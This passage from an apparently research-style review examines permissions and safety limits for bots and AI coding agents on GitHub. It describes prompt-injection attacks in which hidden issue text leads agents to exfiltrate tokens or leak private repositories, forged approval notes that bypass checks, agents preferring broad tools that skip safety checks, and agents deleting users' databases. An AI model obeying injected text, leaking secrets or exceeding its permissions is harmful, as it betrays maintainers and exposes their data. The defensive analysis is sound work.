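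For agents, the best evidence concerns outsiders' access. Controls built into AI actions blocked outsiders' text far more often than checks that projects had added themselves. Wang and colleagues also found that 93 of the 519 workflows they flagged reused an old GitHub template for summarising new issues. The template inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command. GitHub fixed this in February 2026, but the fix didn't carry over to the copies. The template's permissions were fairly narrow, with write access only to issues, so the case shows that a vendor's choices can spread widely but isn't evidence that they spread excess permissions.

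*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the prediction. Differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve, and these differences are larger for agents' pull requests than for people's. Projects may differ just as much in the permissions they grant.

A good test would compare projects that installed an agent shortly before its vendor narrowed the default permissions with projects that installed it shortly after. The prediction would be wrong if both groups had similar levels of excess permissions, or if measures of a project's security practice explained more of the variation than the default did.

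### Optional limits will go mostly unused

People probably won't often use narrower permissions if they have to seek them out. More than three years after GitHub introduced the "permissions" key, fewer than a tenth of the workflows in Huang and Lin's sample used it to set permissions for each job.

The evidence on agents consists mostly of examples. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a reported attack in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that could involve another repository. Some people may keep a broad token to avoid the nuisance of switching, even if they know about the narrower one.

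The prediction would be wrong if most projects that use an agent adopted a narrower permission option within a year of its release, while the broad option remained the default.

### Grants will outlast their tasks

The Heroku and Cline incidents show that access can outlast its purpose, but not how often it does.

A survey of agents today might find little of this even if the prediction is correct, because agents have had less time to finish the tasks that people gave them access for. In Madatha's sample, the median age of agent configuration files was four months, compared with 17 months for workflow files.

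Researchers could instead follow each permission from the day someone grants it and measure the delay before its removal:

Delay = date of removal − date the agent last needed it

The prediction would be wrong if maintainers removed most permissions within a few days after they were last needed. The study would have to include permissions still in place when it ended, because otherwise it would measure only how quickly people removed the ones they remembered.

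### Approval will get lighter as requests increase

People are likely to check each request less carefully as they receive more of them, but the evidence from bots is mixed. Some maintainers stopped watching noisy repositories. However, Dependabot users who changed the limit on open pull requests more often lowered it than raised it, which reduces the number of requests rather than the attention each one gets.

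Evidence on agents is also mixed. In Anthropic's planted test, people refused the dangerous command less often late in a session than early on. But people reviewed a larger share of merged agent pull requests in early 2026 than in mid-2025. If agents were submitting more pull requests by then, people didn't respond by giving up on review, though they may have reviewed each one less carefully.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to sessions with few or many prompts and planting dangerous requests at the same rate in both. If people in the busier sessions caught as large a share of the dangerous requests, the prediction would fail.

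### Serious harm will gather where outsiders can reach write access or secrets

Homebrew's flaw fits this prediction because it let an outsider get a bot to merge harmful code. The attacker in the Heroku thefts used stolen tokens, so that case doesn't fit.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for attacks on agents in about 143 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. They searched for hidden text, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives when it reads the raw text. Of the 43 attacks they found, 24 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted issues. In Google's Gemini CLI project, hidden text in an ordinary-looking bug report told the agent that finds duplicate issues to copy the workflow's token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might reveal it.

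Attackers are therefore trying to misuse agents in this way, though the study counted attempts and didn't measure harm. It also missed any instructions that weren't hidden. Some of the 43 attempts were probably security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. The most common goal, in 19 attempts, was to steal secrets, which may not require write access, so the prediction has to cover access to secrets as well as write access.

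Some of the worst known agent failures involved no outsider. Agents deleted the databases at PocketOS and Replit while working for their own users. A list of incidents can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how many agents were exposed to outsiders in the first place. Researchers need both parts of this ratio:

Concentration = share of serious incidents with exposed agents ÷ share of all agents that are exposed

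An "exposed" agent reads outsiders' text and has standing write access or secrets. If 10% of agents were exposed but accounted for 40% of serious incidents, the concentration (their share of incidents divided by their share of agents) would be 4. A value of 1 or less would refute the prediction that serious incidents are concentrated among exposed agents.

### Where agents are riskier than bots

Unlike a fixed bot, an agent may find a use for an idle permission without any attacker. In tests by Yang and colleagues, most models were more likely to use a broad tool that skipped a safety check than one that affected more people or systems than necessary. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 46% and 13%. An agent may therefore be more likely to use an idle permission that removes an obstacle than one that only lets it affect more people or systems.

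These rates leave out some unnecessary uses of broad tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, point out that the test doesn't count the use of a broad tool if the agent has already tried every narrow one once. But each narrow tool would have worked on a second try.

Agents can also receive instructions from other agents as ordinary text. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example to show that one had claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note. In ten projects, 47 of the notes recorded approvals or bypassed checks. If an agent trusts such notes without checking who wrote them, an outsider could forge an approval without changing the permissions the maintainer gave the agent.

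### Where agents are safer than bots

An agent may detect and refuse a harmful request, whereas Homebrew's bots had no way to detect a harmful pull request that passed their flawed check. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models acting as the targeted agents. The attacks worked on one small, fast model in 19% of cases, and on none of the models once the researchers removed the hidden comments.

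But an outsider can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse the same wording every time and an attacker may learn from each refusal. Still, a low success rate isn't enough protection when anyone can open another issue. An attack that exploits a flaw in a bot's rule may work every time, but fixing the rule stops that attack permanently.

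Agents can also respond to information about their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues repeated the 544 scenarios with eight models, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. These notes reduced the premature use of broad tools by up to 19 percentage points, while notes about response times didn't help. But with most models, the privilege notes mainly delayed the use of a broad tool until the narrow ones had failed.

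Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without a broad tool rose from 19% to 51%. A fixed bot wouldn't respond to such instructions. But the agent still holds the broad permissions, so the instruction doesn't limit what someone who steals its token can do.

Refusing an obviously malicious request is also easier than spotting a subtle mistake. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right only 53% of the time. An agent that refuses to leak a token may therefore still approve a faulty change.

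## Technical limits on what automation can do

A technical limit holds even if a bot's rules are faulty or an agent ignores its instructions. A token without write access to code can't push a commit, no matter who controls the program that uses it. But a limit can work as designed and still prevent little harm, because attackers may want something it doesn't protect, such as the computing power that cryptocurrency miners wanted on GitHub.

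### What would show that a limit reduces harm

Researchers could show this in three ways. They could measure harm in the same projects before and after a change, compare projects with and without a limit during one incident, or stage the same attacks with and without the limit. Each comparison gives a reduction:

Reduction = 1 − (rate of harm with the limit ÷ rate of harm without it)

If an attack leaked secrets from 2% of projects with a limit and 8% of projects without it, the reduction would be 75%. That reduction can be attributed to the limit only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Maintainers who adopt one limit probably adopt others too, so a low rate among them may have several causes.

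To calculate the rates, researchers need to know how many projects the attack could have reached, but incident reports rarely include that number. Adoption figures can't replace it, because a limit can be widely used and still be ineffective. Counts of remaining weaknesses can't replace it either, because most weaknesses probably never lead to harm.

*Granite* comes closest to this standard. Ten staged attacks worked without its per-step limits and failed with them, although the team that built the tool also chose the attacks. The evidence for more common limits is weaker. In the table, "partial" means that a comparison exists but lacks an important number or measures something other than harm. "Reasoned" means that the argument for the limit is based on how it works.

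| Limit | Grade | Closest thing to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower workflow tokens and read-only defaults | Reasoned | Counts of workflow files that declare permissions |
| Pinning actions to an exact commit | Partial, but the best of these | One large attack that pinned workflows avoided |
| Read-only tokens for outside contributions | Reasoned | An attack on a workflow that lacked this protection |
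| Branch protection and required review | Partial | A matched comparison of npm packages |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Partial | One attack in which most of the leaked secrets soon expired |
| Workflow scanners | Partial | Tests of what the scanners detect |
| Agents that propose changes for a separate job to make | Reasoned | Design documents and one demonstrated leak |
| Testing an agent's permissions one at a time | Partial | A controlled test on 399 instruction files |

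### Narrower tokens and read-only defaults

When GitHub introduced the "permissions" key in April 2021, it also let administrators choose what a token could do if a workflow lacked the key. They could choose read and write access to everything or read access to the repository's code. Read and write access remained the default, so maintainers who did nothing got no extra protection.

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise, and new repositories in personal accounts. It left existing ones unchanged. A few months later, GitHub warned that switching an old repository to read-only could break workflows that relied on the broad default, which is probably why it didn't make the switch for everyone.

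The old default can also apply to new projects, because a new repository inherits its organisation's setting. A repository created today in an organisation set up in 2020 still starts with write access unless an administrator has changed the default.

The published prevalence figures can't show how much these changes helped, because they measure different things. The 99.8% that Koishybayev and colleagues reported in 2022 is the share of workflows whose tokens could write. The 46.3% in *Granite* doesn't depend on what GitHub and the maintainers actually granted, so a new default couldn't have changed it.

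Measuring the same workflows repeatedly avoids this problem. Huang and Lin did so and found that more files declared permissions in 2024 than in 2022. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) followed 236,775 workflows from 47,488 repositories until August 2025. It counted 26,410 additions of permissions for whole workflows and 25,708 for single jobs, and interpreted them as gradual refinement.

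That is probably right for many of the workflow-level additions, since the most common one was read access to code. But adding a permission can also expand access, as when a maintainer adds "contents: write" to a job that is read-only by default. The job-level additions included many permissions of this kind, so the total doesn't show how much access maintainers removed.

No published study appears to have measured whether the 2023 default reduced harm, or even excess permissions. Researchers could compare organisations created in the weeks before and after the change, which probably differ little except in their default. The logs of public workflow runs would show how many tokens still had write access. Measuring harm would take far more organisations, because attacks are rare.

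### Pinning and the tj-actions attack

A workflow can refer to an action by a tag (a version label such as v4) or by a commit hash, a long code that identifies one exact state of the action's files. The action's owner can move a tag to different code but can't change what a hash refers to. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) summarises GitHub's advice that only a full hash keeps an action's version from changing, and notes that GitHub offers a policy to require one.

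Even a precise version tag offered no protection in the tj-actions attack of March 2025. Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that the attackers pointed all 361 of the action's tags to the malicious commit. A workflow set to use version 45.0.7 therefore got the malicious code, just like one set to use version 45.

The attack allows a natural comparison of workflows that used tags with those that used hashes. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* cites the security company Endor Labs, which counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack, and 218 of those leaked secrets.

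The other 396 repositories ran the action without leaking anything. Endor Labs explains that some had pinned it to a hash and others had run it before the attackers moved the tags, but Daily Security Review doesn't report how many were in each group. If 300 pinned repositories had run the action during the attack without leaking, that would be strong evidence that pinning protected them, but five would be weak evidence. Researchers would need to count the pinned repositories that ran the action after the tags moved.

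There is still good reason to think pinning worked. OX Security reports that users who had pinned the action to a hash were unaffected unless they updated the hash during the attack. A hash always fetches the same code, however careful the maintainers are in other ways, so the usual concern that projects that pin are also more careful in general matters less here.

The exception for updates matters because bots often make them. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* found that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, made 562,093 of the version updates to actions in its data. The malicious commit had the title of a routine dependency update, and a project that merged updates automatically could have replaced a safe hash with the malicious one. Waiting a few days before accepting new versions would have avoided this, since the attack lasted only about a day.

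Pinning can also fail when a pinned action calls a second one by its tag, because an attacker can still change the second. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 other actions directly use reviewdog/action-setup, which attackers also compromised in March 2025. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found a similar problem with npm packages, where pinning only direct dependencies created a lot of work and gave little protection because most projects had many more indirect ones. The work may be lighter for actions, since the median workflow in Fares and colleagues' sample used only three.

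It's unclear how many projects pin their actions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* found at least one hash in only 6.3% of 382 workflows, but in the study of workflow histories, updates involved hashes about 239,000 times and tags about 242,000 times. Both findings can be true because projects that pin show up more often in a count of updates. A maintainer has to change a hash for every new release, while a tag such as v4 can stay the same for years.

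### Read-only tokens for outside contributions

GitHub provides a read-only token for pull requests from public forks, and an outsider can't get write access by adding "contents: write" to the workflow file in the pull request. This rule applies to every project, so researchers have no comparison group for measuring its effect.

Fares and colleagues describe an August 2024 attack on the Azure Karpenter Provider project, where a workflow bypassed the usual restrictions on forks. The workflow ran code from an untrusted fork with the project's own authority, and the attack exposed privileged credentials. Under the restrictions, the code would still have run, but without those credentials. This single case can't show how often the restrictions prevent harm.

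Maintainers have legitimate reasons to bypass the rule. Facebook's React project, for example, uses the "pull_request_target" trigger because announcing pull requests in a chat channel requires a secret. Of the 2,722 workflows that Fares and colleagues scanned, zizmor flagged 184 for triggers that let outsiders start a job with the repository's authority. Poutine, which also looks for a risky step after the trigger, flagged 112. Many of these may be safe, but a maintainer has to check each one.

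### Branch protection and required review

A branch protection rule makes GitHub reject changes to a chosen branch unless they meet certain conditions, such as approval by a reviewer. Maintainers can use one to require approval of an agent's work. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) recommends such rules, along with restrictive tokens, and predicts that they will need little or no upkeep. Its recommendations are based on a ranking of risk and effort, not on a measured reduction in harm.

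Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, come closer to measuring results. They used Scorecard, one of the scanners that Fares and colleagues tested, to rate the security practices of about 146,000 npm packages. They compared the ratings with the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities, how long packages took to replace vulnerable dependencies, and how long they took to update dependencies in general. They also statistically matched packages with similar characteristics, such as age, size and popularity.

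Packages with higher overall ratings had fewer unfixed vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner. Branch protection and code review were strongly associated with the outcomes, but the same practice could be linked to a better result on one measure and a worse result on another. One possible reason is that required reviews slow down updates.

The outcomes are also a poor test of limits on automation, because a package can be slow to replace an old library without any bot or agent misusing its access. Scorecard couldn't rate token permissions for 74.4% of the repositories, largely because they had no GitHub workflows. Matching also can't account for unmeasured characteristics, such as how much the maintainers care about security.

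Required review can stop a bot from changing the main branch unseen, but it doesn't stop the bot from leaking a secret or publishing a package. If the project accepts automated approvals, an attacker who controls a second program may be able to use it to approve the bot's changes.

### Tokens that cover less and expire sooner

A GitHub App can request a token with fewer permissions, or for fewer repositories, than the app itself has. For example, an app with write access to 40 repositories could use a read-only token for one of them while it prepares a comment. Someone who stole that token could only read that repository, for at most an hour. This limit doesn't help if someone gets the app's private key, as the researchers who broke into CodeRabbit did, because they can then request tokens with the app's full permissions on all its repositories.

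The app's developer has to ask for the narrower token. GitHub explains that a token gets all of the app's permissions unless the request lists specific ones, and the same applies to repositories. A maintainer who installs the app can't tell from its list of permissions whether the developer requests narrower tokens.

GitHub now also rejects overly complex requests, such as those that list more than 500 repositories. An app that reaches the limit can ask for less, but two of GitHub's suggested solutions are to give the app access to every repository or to request an ordinary token with full access. This probably affects few apps so far, because when GitHub introduced the limit, it was about eight times what any app used.

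The best evidence for using short-lived tokens comes from the tj-actions attack. SecurityWeek reports that most of the secrets leaked from the 218 repositories were tokens that expired when the workflow run ended, so someone who found one in a log the next day couldn't have used it. The attack also exposed longer-lived secrets, which allows a comparison, but nobody has published how many of either kind the thieves used. Expiry also doesn't protect against malicious code that uses the token while the job is still running.

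### What workflow scanners detect

A scanner can reduce harm only if it finds real weaknesses and someone fixes them. Fares and colleagues chose their nine scanners from 30 candidates and sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten kinds of weakness. Only zizmor had rules for all ten. Three scanners looked only for unpinned actions, but they could also fix them automatically by replacing tags with hashes.

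The researchers checked 54 workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, 330 of which were unpinned actions or other unpinned components. Only four workflows had no weaknesses. The table shows how well five scanners found the weaknesses.

| Scanner | Share of its warnings that were correct | Share of the 330 it found |
|---|---|---|
| frizbee | 100% | 73% |
| pinny | 99% | 87% |
| scharf | 99% | 90% |
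| scorecard | 89% | 98% |
| zizmor | 100% | 14% |

Simple tools therefore do well at this task, probably because a program can easily recognise a hash. Other weaknesses require more judgement. Poutine and zizmor both check for seven other kinds, including excessive permissions and unsafe triggers, and the researchers found 71 cases of these. The reported accuracy rates imply roughly these counts:

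| Scanner | Warnings | Real weaknesses found | False alarms | Weaknesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poutine | 14 | 8 | 6 | 63 |
| zizmor | 182 | 42 | 140 | 29 |

A maintainer using zizmor would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real weakness. Poutine would raise few false alarms but miss most of the weaknesses. As with noisy bots, people may stop reading the warnings if there are too many.

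Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, got very different results for zizmor. In a random sample of 200 workflow files, they judged 96.8% of its warnings correct and estimated that it found 99.1% of the weaknesses. They used a newer version, which may have improved. Their method also differed. They reviewed zizmor's warnings and then looked for weaknesses it had missed, while Fares and colleagues labelled the workflows according to their own list of weaknesses. Reviewers who start from a scanner's warnings may be more likely to accept its definition of a weakness.

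Neither study compared attacks on projects that use scanners with attacks on projects that don't.

### Letting an agent propose changes that another job makes

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies several of these limits together. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as an untrusted process with read-only permissions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a workflow handles the agent's changes in three stages:

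1. The agent reads the repository and records the changes it wants, such as a new issue or comment. It can't make them itself.
2. After the agent has finished, a program checks the recorded changes. It rejects types of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces a maximum number, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.
3. The workflow then makes the changes that pass, using write permissions that the agent never had.

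The agent also runs without access to secrets. A separate program holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model, and another does the same for outside tools. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. The steps of an ordinary job have no such separation.

Suppose an outsider opens an issue with hidden instructions to push a commit, post 200 comments and reveal the model's key. The agent can't push the commit, and it doesn't have the key. If whoever set up the agent allowed it one comment, the other 199 won't appear. But the agent could still post one misleading comment. If it was also allowed to open pull requests, it could propose a change with a subtle flaw that a reviewer would have to notice.

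Some protections don't require any work from the maintainer. GitHub pins actions to hashes when it turns the author's instructions into a workflow, and it is designed to check the result with actionlint, zizmor and poutine. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that agents triggered by pull requests don't run on those from forks unless the workflow's author allows it. If defaults matter as much as the findings on bots suggest, these defaults may protect more projects than optional limits would.

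The main weakness is that reading can also cause harm. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma demonstrated in July 2026. Text in a public issue led an agent with read access to private repositories to leak their contents in a public comment. Making the agent's changes in a separate job didn't prevent the leak, because posting a comment was allowed. A job's standard token covers only one repository, so the workflow presumably also had a broader credential.

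GitHub's documents explain the design but don't report how often attacks succeed against it. A controlled test could run the same agent on the same malicious issues twice, once with direct write access and once with a separate job for writing. It should also count the ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a system that blocks everything would pass a test that measured only attacks.

### Testing permissions one at a time

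An agent with no write access may still have other permissions it doesn't need, such as access to private files or the internet. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find these unneeded permissions. Aletheia examines files such as AGENTS.md, in which an attacker could hide harmful instructions for a coding agent.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's instruction file also contains an instruction for the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model translates this instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the upload program and connecting to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times with the same instructions, withholding a different permission each time.

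Let C be the full set of permissions and C − p the set without permission p. Aletheia counts p as unnecessary if all three of these conditions hold:

- The finished code passes its tests with C.
- It also passes them with C − p.
- The agent can access less with C − p than with C.

The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run wouldn't show that the file was unnecessary. A task with n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

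Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 instruction files with attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all 314 attacks and three of the harmless files (3.5%). On the harmless files, a check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

These results are impressive, but the setting was easy. Every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function doesn't require sending files to a stranger, so almost any such request would stand out. If a project regularly publishes packages, its file might contain a legitimate upload instruction, which would also look unnecessary in a renaming task. Shi and colleagues recommend testing files with tasks that cover their intended use, and have yet to compare Aletheia with other defences.

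False alarms could also outnumber real attacks in ordinary use. If one in 1,000 instruction files were malicious, Aletheia would flag that file and about 35 harmless ones at the rates in the test. The test included only 85 harmless files, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

The method tests permissions on the agent's machine, not its GitHub token, but a maintainer could try the same approach with a token. An agent with four write permissions would need five runs per task. The results would be harder to interpret than they look:

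- A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because an agent may fail for other reasons.
- Two permissions may each be unnecessary only because the other is available, so removing both could break the task.
- A permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for the next.

Aletheia therefore identifies permissions to question, but doesn't produce a complete list of those an agent should have.

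### What the limits cost

A permission that is too narrow can break a build, and finding the right one may take several attempts. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* found 29,932 workflows with at least one burst of edits, meaning three or more changes, each within an hour of the one before. The study suggests that maintainers were fixing failures by trial and error, though it didn't check the logs. It doesn't show how many of these failures involved permissions.

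The work also continues after the build runs. Half of the workflows changed at least every 82 days on average, and any change could alter the permissions a workflow needs. Many projects maintain release branches, separate lines of code for older versions, and each branch can have its own copy of a workflow. A maintainer who fixes the main copy has to fix the others too.

Ma and colleagues used zizmor to find 69,865 security fixes to workflows and checked whether the fixes had reached the projects' release branches. Of 474,490 branches, 47.3% still had the weakness, and another 36.1% didn't contain the workflow. Among branches that contained the workflow, unpinned actions remained in 91.6% of cases and excessive permissions in 81.7%. When maintainers deliberately copied a fix to a release branch, the median delay was 243 days.

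Some of these branches may be harmless, because an old workflow is dangerous only if something can still start it. But the share of branches that still had a weakness was about the same among those updated in the previous six months, so the problem isn't limited to abandoned code. The affected projects had an average of 31 branches each with a remaining weakness, which helps explain why few maintainers fix them all by hand.

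This work can be automated, but imperfectly. Ma and colleagues built a tool that produced a fix for 67.9% of 12,000 affected files, and accepted a fix only if a new scan showed that the weakness was gone. They reported 176 fixes to projects, and maintainers confirmed or applied 44. A tool that applied such fixes itself would need permission to edit workflow files, one of the most powerful permissions a bot can have.

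The main drawback of restricting agents is that it makes them less useful. GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between security and utility in keeping secrets from agents, because coding requires compilers, scripts and other tools that may be stored alongside sensitive files. GitHub lets the agent read most of the machine's files but not change them, and hides selected folders. The separate job for writing also adds time to each run.

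*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes an untested way to reduce this burden. An agent would start with little access and could borrow more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. In the paper's example, write access would use three times as much of the budget as read access, and administrator access nine times as much.

The price would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. Let φ be the share of these three that the agent has already had during the session. The multiplier is:

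s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The price is multiplied by 1.5 with one of the three and by 3 with two. The system would refuse the third at any price. This rule would have blocked an attack like GitLost, but it would also stop an agent from reading a stranger's bug report, checking it against private code and posting a reply in the same session.

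## Rules that projects set for bots and AI contributors

Projects can also limit automation by agreeing on rules, without changing any software. Maintainers decide how often a bot may comment, who can let it merge code, and whether outsiders may submit AI-written work. Rules can cover things that GitHub's permissions can't, but they only work if people follow them or somebody enforces them.

### Making bots quieter

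Noise was the most common complaint in research on bots, and the advice to bot developers mostly deals with it. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2022) presents seven guidelines based on earlier surveys, interviews and design sessions.

| Guideline | Example |
|---|---|
| Give clear, concise information | Report the overall test coverage and link to the details |
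| Show it in a suitable place | Use a status mark for a simple pass or fail, not a comment |
| Tell people what they can do | Suggest changes when coverage falls |
| Don't imitate a person | Leave out greetings and offers of help |
| Make the bot's purpose clear | Add a sentence about it under each comment |
| Let people configure notifications | Offer a "do not disturb" mode |
| Document different ways to install it | Show what each setting will make the bot do |

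None of the seven guidelines covers how much access a bot should have. The two about purpose and documentation come closest, because a maintainer who knows what a bot is for can more easily work out which permissions it needs. But a bot could follow all seven and still have write access to code it never changes.

Wessel and colleagues also built a prototype mediator bot that gathers other bots' messages in a separate tab of the pull request. It summarises only the latest message from each bot and groups the results, for example under "warnings". People can open a timeline to read earlier messages too. Newcomers see a different version, with a welcome message, a link to the project's guidelines and the bots' results one step at a time.

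The design came from the earlier sessions, in which 32 practitioners completed an unfinished story about a mediator bot and raised concerns. Such sessions are a reasonable way to learn what people want from the bot, but they can't show whether it would reduce interruptions in a working project. A diagram in the article lists an experimental study of the prototype as a research step, but the article gives no results from one. A useful test would turn the mediator on for a random half of a project's pull requests, then compare how many notifications people received and how many real warnings they missed in each half.

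A mediator might also improve oversight if people who would otherwise mute a noisy repository keep watching it, but it can't help them notice unused permissions.

### Who may give a bot authority

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets a bot merge pull requests but leaves the decision to people. Files named OWNERS list who may approve changes to each part of the code. The bot merges a pull request only after the appropriate owners have approved it and the tests have passed.

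The OWNERS approval rule controls what the bot merges in normal use, but the bot still needs write access to the code. Someone who stole its credential could ignore the OWNERS files unless a technical limit, such as branch protection, stopped them. The rule also works only if people give the approvals. In Homebrew's 2021 incident, one program approved the change and another merged it.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, makes some of these decisions centrally. Its projects must pin third-party actions to a commit they have reviewed, and they need authorisation from the foundation's infrastructure team before a workflow may push changes to code intended for an official release. The people who want the automation therefore don't decide alone what it may do. This could prevent excess access at the start, but stopping permission creep also requires someone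 to check again later.

### Four approaches to AI contributions

Rules about AI-generated work are much newer. Many respond to what maintainers call AI slop, low-quality generated submissions that take little effort to produce but still take time to review. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) collected 281 AI contribution policies. They found 245 of these in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, so their search detected a policy in about 12% of those repositories. The other 36 came from well-known projects and organisations that they added. They also dated 92 separate policy files, of which 84 were from 2026.

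The table shows four approaches, with wording that Hora and colleagues quote.

| Project | Approach | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Zig, a programming language | Ban | "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose" |
| Deno, a program that runs JavaScript | Disclosure | "you must disclose this in your PR description" |
| Mastodon, social network software | A responsible human | "The human contributor is the sole party responsible for the contribution" |
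| PocketBase, a tool for building applications | Limits on who may submit | "only existing collaborators can open a PR" |

Zig's ban spares maintainers from judging each use of AI, but it excludes good work. Deno doesn't penalise people for using AI, but it rejects a pull request if maintainers suspect the contributor hid their use of it. Mastodon's rule gives reviewers someone to question. PocketBase described its restriction as temporary and invited outsiders to open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code. Its rule is the easiest to enforce, because maintainers can see who is a collaborator without having to work out who used AI.

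Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Many of the permissive policies set conditions. Across all 281, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement (such as reviewing and testing the code), 48.8% require disclosure of AI use, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. Hora and colleagues take the new study's higher figure as a sign that projects aren't moving towards restriction. But the new study covered twice as many repositories, searched another type of file and added the 36 well-known projects, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

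Requiring a responsible human fits what reviewers say they want. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. If ownership were unclear, 29.3% would pause their review of an AI-written pull request, and 14.6% would do so for a human-written one. If they were still uncertain at the end of the review, 43.9% would block the AI-written change and 19.4% would block the human-written one.

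*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, also based on a survey of 239 practitioners, found that respondents didn't reject work merely because an AI wrote it. They wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, and evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted someone to answer questions and maintain the code once it was merged. The reviewers were describing their own standards, which they may apply less strictly when they are busy.

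### How projects enforce the rules

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted some of the pull requests that these policies are meant to stop. They searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label showed that maintainers considered them slop, and found 1,786 in 76 repositories up to the end of July 2026. The true number is probably higher, because projects that close such pull requests without marking them don't appear in the data.

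13.9% of the authors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the projects may not have required disclosure, so these figures don't measure compliance with disclosure rules. The sample also leaves out people who disclosed their use of AI and submitted good work.

The most common reason maintainers gave was a breach of the project's AI policy, in 141 cases. In another 117, they said only that the work looked AI-generated. They gave no reason in 439 cases, mostly in two repositories, the Python tools Transformers and Click. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, but that doesn't show that maintainers were right about the rest, because someone whose first contribution is wrongly called slop may leave without objecting.

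In June, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers cap how many open pull requests each person without write access may have, which doesn't require anyone to detect AI. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains how to apply the cap to all of an organisation's repositories.

Such a cap can stop one person from flooding a project, but the figures from Raskin and colleagues suggest that it would do little against slop, because most people with flagged pull requests in their data had only one. In Click, 256 people opened the 291 flagged pull requests, so even a limit of one per person would have let through 256 of them (88%). In Transformers, the same limit would have let through 298 of 454 (66%).

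Some projects use bots to enforce their rules, and bots closed 5.9% of the closed pull requests in the sample. One project's workflow closes a pull request if the description lacks proof of testing. Another flags authors with new accounts or an unusually high number of recent forks. A bot in the Electron project posts a message inviting authors to resubmit if it closed their work by mistake.

A bot needs write access to pull requests to close them, so a rule meant to keep out other people's automation can lead a project to give its own automation more authority. The stale bot studies are a reason for caution, since a bot that closes pull requests may also drive away people the project wants to keep.

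### Do AI policies change anything?

The most relevant study is by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, who analysed 385 AI policies in 2026. Rahman and colleagues cite it as finding that policy adoption was associated with more disclosure of AI use and more extensive review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* adds that code quality also differed. Hora and colleagues go further and write that adoption "brings benefits".

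An association wouldn't justify that wording. Most of the policy files that Hora and colleagues dated were created in 2026, and the number of pull requests flagged as slop rose from 62 in January to 342 in May of that year. A project that adopted a policy that spring would probably have seen more AI-generated work, and more discussion of it, with or without the policy. Maintainers who write a policy may also be the ones who review most carefully.

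To separate the policy's effect from these trends, researchers could compare projects that adopted one with similar projects that hadn't:

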